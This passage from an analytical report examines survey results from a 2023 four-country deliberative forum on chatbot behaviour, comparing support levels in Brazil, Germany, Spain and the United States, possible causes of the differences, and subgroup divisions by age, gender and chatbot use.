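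| Viewpoints from "the country in which they were created" | 77.4 | 51.4 | 47.9 | 57.7 | 33.7 | 29.5 |
| Any use within legal bounds | 63.7 | 47.3 | 47.5 | 41.8 | 19.0 | 21.9 |
| Human-like (plain question) | 48.2 | 39.6 | 53.7 | 43.4 | 9.8 | 14.1 |
| Limit entertaining chatbots to their purpose | 47.9 | 48.5 | 56.2 | 58.3 | 1.9 | 10.4 |
| Offensive answers from all chatbots, if users are informed | 49.7 | 41.9 | 50.8 | 50.7 | 14.9 | 8.9 |
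| Unpredictable and edgy answers from chatbots for amusement | 49.3 | 47.7 | 55.8 | 49.3 | 9.7 | 8.1 |
| Offensive answers from entertaining chatbots | 45.7 | 44.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 | 14.9 | 7.9 |
| **Majority in all four** | | | | | | |
| Use online activity with permission | 83.2 | 58.4 | 79.6 | 70.6 | 25.3 | 24.8 |
| As human-like as possible, if the user is informed | 63.4 | 57.9 | 61.5 | 51.7 | 7.4 | 11.7 |
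| Use past conversations, if users are informed and can delete them | 83.4 | 81.4 | 87.8 | 78.0 | 10.9 | 9.8 |
| Predictable answers from chatbots for information | 75.8 | 75.0 | 74.8 | 75.8 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| **Majority in none** | | | | | | |
| Secret help with relationships | 29.0 | 18.3 | 18.7 | 25.9 | 19.3 | 10.7 |
| Any use, including romance, if users are informed | 37.7 | 37.2 | 37.2 | 36.6 | 11.9 | 1.1 |

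### Similar levels of support

After the discussions, the median gap between the highest and lowest country across the 36 items was between 10 and 11 points. Some of that gap is noise, because even if support for a proposal were identical in all four countries, samples of this size would tend to put the highest and lowest about five points apart. The one-point gaps on predictable information and on romance must be partly luck, because even four samples from a single population would rarely be that close.

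Countries with the same majority view often had quite different levels of support, and countries with similar levels were often split. All four had the same majority view on using online activity with permission, despite a gap of 25 points. Four of the eight items that divided the countries had smaller gaps than is typical, and count as disagreements only because support was just above half in one country and just below it in another. These four include all three items on offence and edginess. On the first three items in the table, however, the countries were far apart.

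Nine gaps were larger than 15 points. Seven of them concerned either people's online activity or the sources and viewpoints that chatbots should use. The countries were generally closer on how chatbots should behave in conversation.

### Moving in the same direction

Support moved in the same direction in all four countries on 15 of the 36 items, rising on 13 and falling on 2. If each country had moved up or down at random, about four or five items would have matched. But support tends to rise everywhere when undecided people make up their minds, so average ratings are a better test. Of the 35 items with published averages for both groups, participants' averages moved in the same direction in all four countries on 13, compared with three for the control group. The discussions probably pushed people in different countries in a common direction on some subjects, although no proposal showed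 a statistically significant effect in all four.

Support moved in the same direction in all four countries on 15 items, but the gap between the countries grew on 7 of them. For example, support for limiting entertaining chatbots to their purpose rose by about 15 points in Spain and the United States but only 6 to 8 in Brazil and Germany, so countries that had started within two points of each other finished ten points apart.

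The gaps in support between countries narrowed on 23 items, widened on 12 and stayed the same on one. The average gap fell from 14.6 points to 12.5. The gap between the highest and lowest countries' average ratings also shrank, from 1.15 to 0.99 points on the 11-point scale, while in the control group it grew slightly, from 0.89 to 0.94. The discussions may therefore have brought the countries closer together. However, the participants' country averages started further apart than the control group's and ended about as far apart, so part of the initial gap may have been chance variation in the first survey.

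If Broxmeyer meant consensus between countries, Meta's claim of movement towards consensus is true for about two thirds of the items. In the conversations, however, the Behavioral Insights Team noticed distinct national priorities emerging as the discussions went on, particularly about acceptable uses and design features. The survey partly supports this, as the gaps between countries widened on both proposals about users' emotions, both about keeping chatbots to their purpose, and two of the three questions about human-like design.

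### What set each country apart

Brazil and Germany were the least alike, differing by an average of 9 points per item. Every other pair differed by 6 or 7 points.

Brazilians were the most supportive on 14 items. They stood out for their willingness to let chatbots use online activity, whether or not the item mentioned permission, and to let people use chatbots in any legal way. They were the least supportive of limiting chatbots to their purpose. But only 30% wanted chatbots to use past conversations without informing the user, a smaller share than in Spain or the United States.

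Germans were the least supportive on 17 of the 36 items, including both proposals on online activity, all three on offensive answers, and human-like chatbots when the question didn't mention informing users. But they gave the strongest support of any country to scientific and major press sources, to excluding viewpoints that conflict with human rights, and to chatbots responding to emotional cues. Their caution was mostly about personal data and about chatbots that offend or seem human.

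Spain had the highest support for all three proposals on past conversations and was the only country where a majority supported human-like chatbots on the plain question. It had the lowest support on only two items, one of them by 0.2 percentage points. Americans were the most supportive of keeping chatbots to their purpose, standardising responses and letting users control predictability. They were the least supportive of having chatbots rely on global bodies or on science and the major press, though 65% still supported each.

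### Why the countries may have differed

Age can explain only a small part of the largest gap between the countries, the 33 points between Brazil and Germany on using online activity when permission wasn't mentioned. The average participant was 39 in Brazil and 52 in Germany, and in Brazil people aged 55 and over did withdraw support from several proposals on data during the discussions. But people over 54 made up 52% of the German participants and 19% of the Brazilian ones, so if their support were 20 points lower than younger people's in both countries, the countries would differ by only about 7 points. Age would account for all 33 points only if every younger participant supported the proposal and every older one didn't. Spain and the United States, whose participants had almost the same average age, were still 15 points apart.

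The tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes also varies between countries. Harzing (2017), in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?*, summarises a study of 26 countries in which this tendency was stronger in Southern Europe and most of Latin America than in Northern and Western Europe. The forum's results fit this pattern, with support across all 36 items averaging 59% in Brazil, 58% in Spain and 55% in both Germany and the United States.

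However, a difference of four or five points in the general tendency to agree can't explain a gap of 33 points on one proposal. It might explain several of the smaller gaps, but it can't simply be subtracted from them. *Acquiescence and Extremity in Cross-National Surveys* (Van Dijk, Datema and colleagues, 2009) analysed five subjects from a large international survey and found that the tendency to agree varied with the subject. On an index from −1 to 1, it averaged 0.20 for questions about social inequality and 0.07 for questions about government. Brazilians might similarly be quicker to agree about data than about offensive jokes.

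Brazilians may also use the ends of the scale more. *Lost in translation?*, by Courtright and Pashupati, describes a test with 20,000 respondents in ten countries, in which people in Brazil and Mexico were the most likely to give extreme answers. This affects average ratings more than the percentages in favour, where a 7 and a 10 count the same. The test also suggests that long scales like the forum's reduce both extreme answers and general agreeableness. But Harzing found that moving from five points to seven reduced agreeableness very little, while asking people to rank the options removed it. The forum question closest to a ranking was the one on disclosure, which made people choose, and the same answer came first in all four countries.

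Translation could explain odd results on single proposals, such as Brazil's enthusiasm for viewpoints from "the country in which they were created". It is a weaker explanation for a pattern that runs through several proposals, like the German reluctance about data, unless the translators used the same off-putting phrase each time. Harzing reports that countries differ more when people answer in their own languages than when they all answer in English, but this could be because translations create differences or because a shared foreign language hides real ones.

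The quality of YouGov's panels may have varied as well. The control group, a separate sample from the same panels, offers a partial check. After the forum, Brazilian participants rated the use of online activity, with no mention of permission, an average of 2.81 points higher than German participants did. The difference in the control group was 1.99 points. The gap therefore also appeared among people who did not attend, but the participants' ratings probably exaggerate it.

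The control group can't reveal a bias that the whole panel shares, and there is some reason to suspect one in Brazil. Brazilians were the forum's most positive participants about AI, and Americans were the least positive. Yet *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), which reports a 2025 survey of 25 countries, found that roughly half of adults in both countries were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use. The survey was done two years after the forum and used a different question, so the results don't strictly conflict. But it also found that in many countries people who go online less often are more likely to be mainly concerned. An online panel has few such people and none who are never online. If people who are rarely or never online are also warier of sharing data, the forum overstated Brazil's openness.

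None of these explanations seems large enough to account for the whole difference between Brazil and Germany on personal data, so much of it is most likely a real difference in opinion. The forum can't show where that difference comes from. The law alone doesn't explain it well, since Germany and Spain share the European Union's data-protection rules and were 26 points apart.

### Divisions inside each country

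Chang and colleagues report differences by gender, age, education and chatbot use in percentage points, but their numbers are almost certainly average ratings multiplied by ten. They put support for human-like chatbots in Brazil at 59.9% among men and 52.7% among women before the discussions, and 62.7% and 48.8% afterwards. There were about as many men as women, so overall support would have been roughly 56% both times, but their main table lists 47.5% and 48.2%. The average ratings on the same question were 5.64 and 5.59, which become 56.4 and 55.9 when multiplied by ten and match the 56% almost exactly.

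A difference of "20 percentage points" between two groups therefore probably means two points on the 11-point scale. The 30-point fall in young Brazilians' support for using past conversations without telling the user would then be a drop of about three points in their average rating. Both are still large differences by the forum's standards.

The sharpest divide was by age in the United States. Before the discussions, Americans under 45 were more favourable than older Americans to romance with chatbots, to any legal use and to help with relationships, by two to four points on the scale. The four countries' averages on romance were within 0.9 points of each other at the time. A 30-year-old American and a 60-year-old American were therefore likely to disagree about romance far more than the average American and the average German did. This would still hold if the figures were percentages,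 because the countries were then only 12 points apart. By the end, the age gaps had shrunk slightly or not at all.

American men were also about two points more favourable to romance than women, and people who had used chatbots were two to three points more favourable than those who hadn't. These differences can't be added up, because the same people may be young, male and regular users, and Chang and colleagues don't separate the three factors.

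In Germany, men and women differed most on offensive answers. Men were mildly in favour on average, at around 6 out of 10, while women were against, at around 3.5. The discussions did little to change this. On the same three proposals, the highest and lowest countries finished less than a point apart. Spanish men were also almost two points more favourable than Spanish women to offensive answers if users are informed. Brazilian men and women agreed more, with no gap above 1.4 points.

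Outside the United States, people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't held fairly similar views. The largest early difference in Spain was about 1.5 points, on human-like chatbots. Such gaps usually narrowed a little during the forum. One exception was in Brazil, where the gap widened because people who hadn't used chatbots turned against offensive answers.

Several of the more striking subgroup results rest on very few people. Chang and colleagues report that Spaniards with no more than a primary education were far less keen on predictable answers than other Spaniards, a gap equivalent to three to four points on the scale, but this group had only four people. The corresponding American group, which agreed less with almost every proposal, had eleven. Young Germans' views on offensive and human-like chatbots diverged from those of older Germans, and young Spaniards became less favourable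 to romance while older Spaniards became more so, but the samples included only about 28 Germans and 35 Spaniards aged 18 to 24. An average from a group of that size can easily be wrong by a point. Chang and colleagues call many subgroup differences "significant" without publishing a test of any of them.

### Beyond the four countries

None of the four countries is in Africa or Asia, and they don't cover the full range of general optimism about AI that later forums found. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) lists the share of participants in nine countries who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives. After discussion, the 2024 shares in Nigeria (88.7%), Turkey (87.8%), Saudi Arabia (83.9%) and India (83.1%) were all higher than Brazil's 81.7%, the highest of the original four. South Africa's share, 63.8%, was closer to Germany's. The later date and different topic may explain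 part of the difference.

Nobody has put the 2023 proposals to comparable groups in those other countries. Twenty-one items had a majority in all four countries. Adding more countries to the comparison on the same items could not raise that number or narrow the gap between the highest and lowest country.
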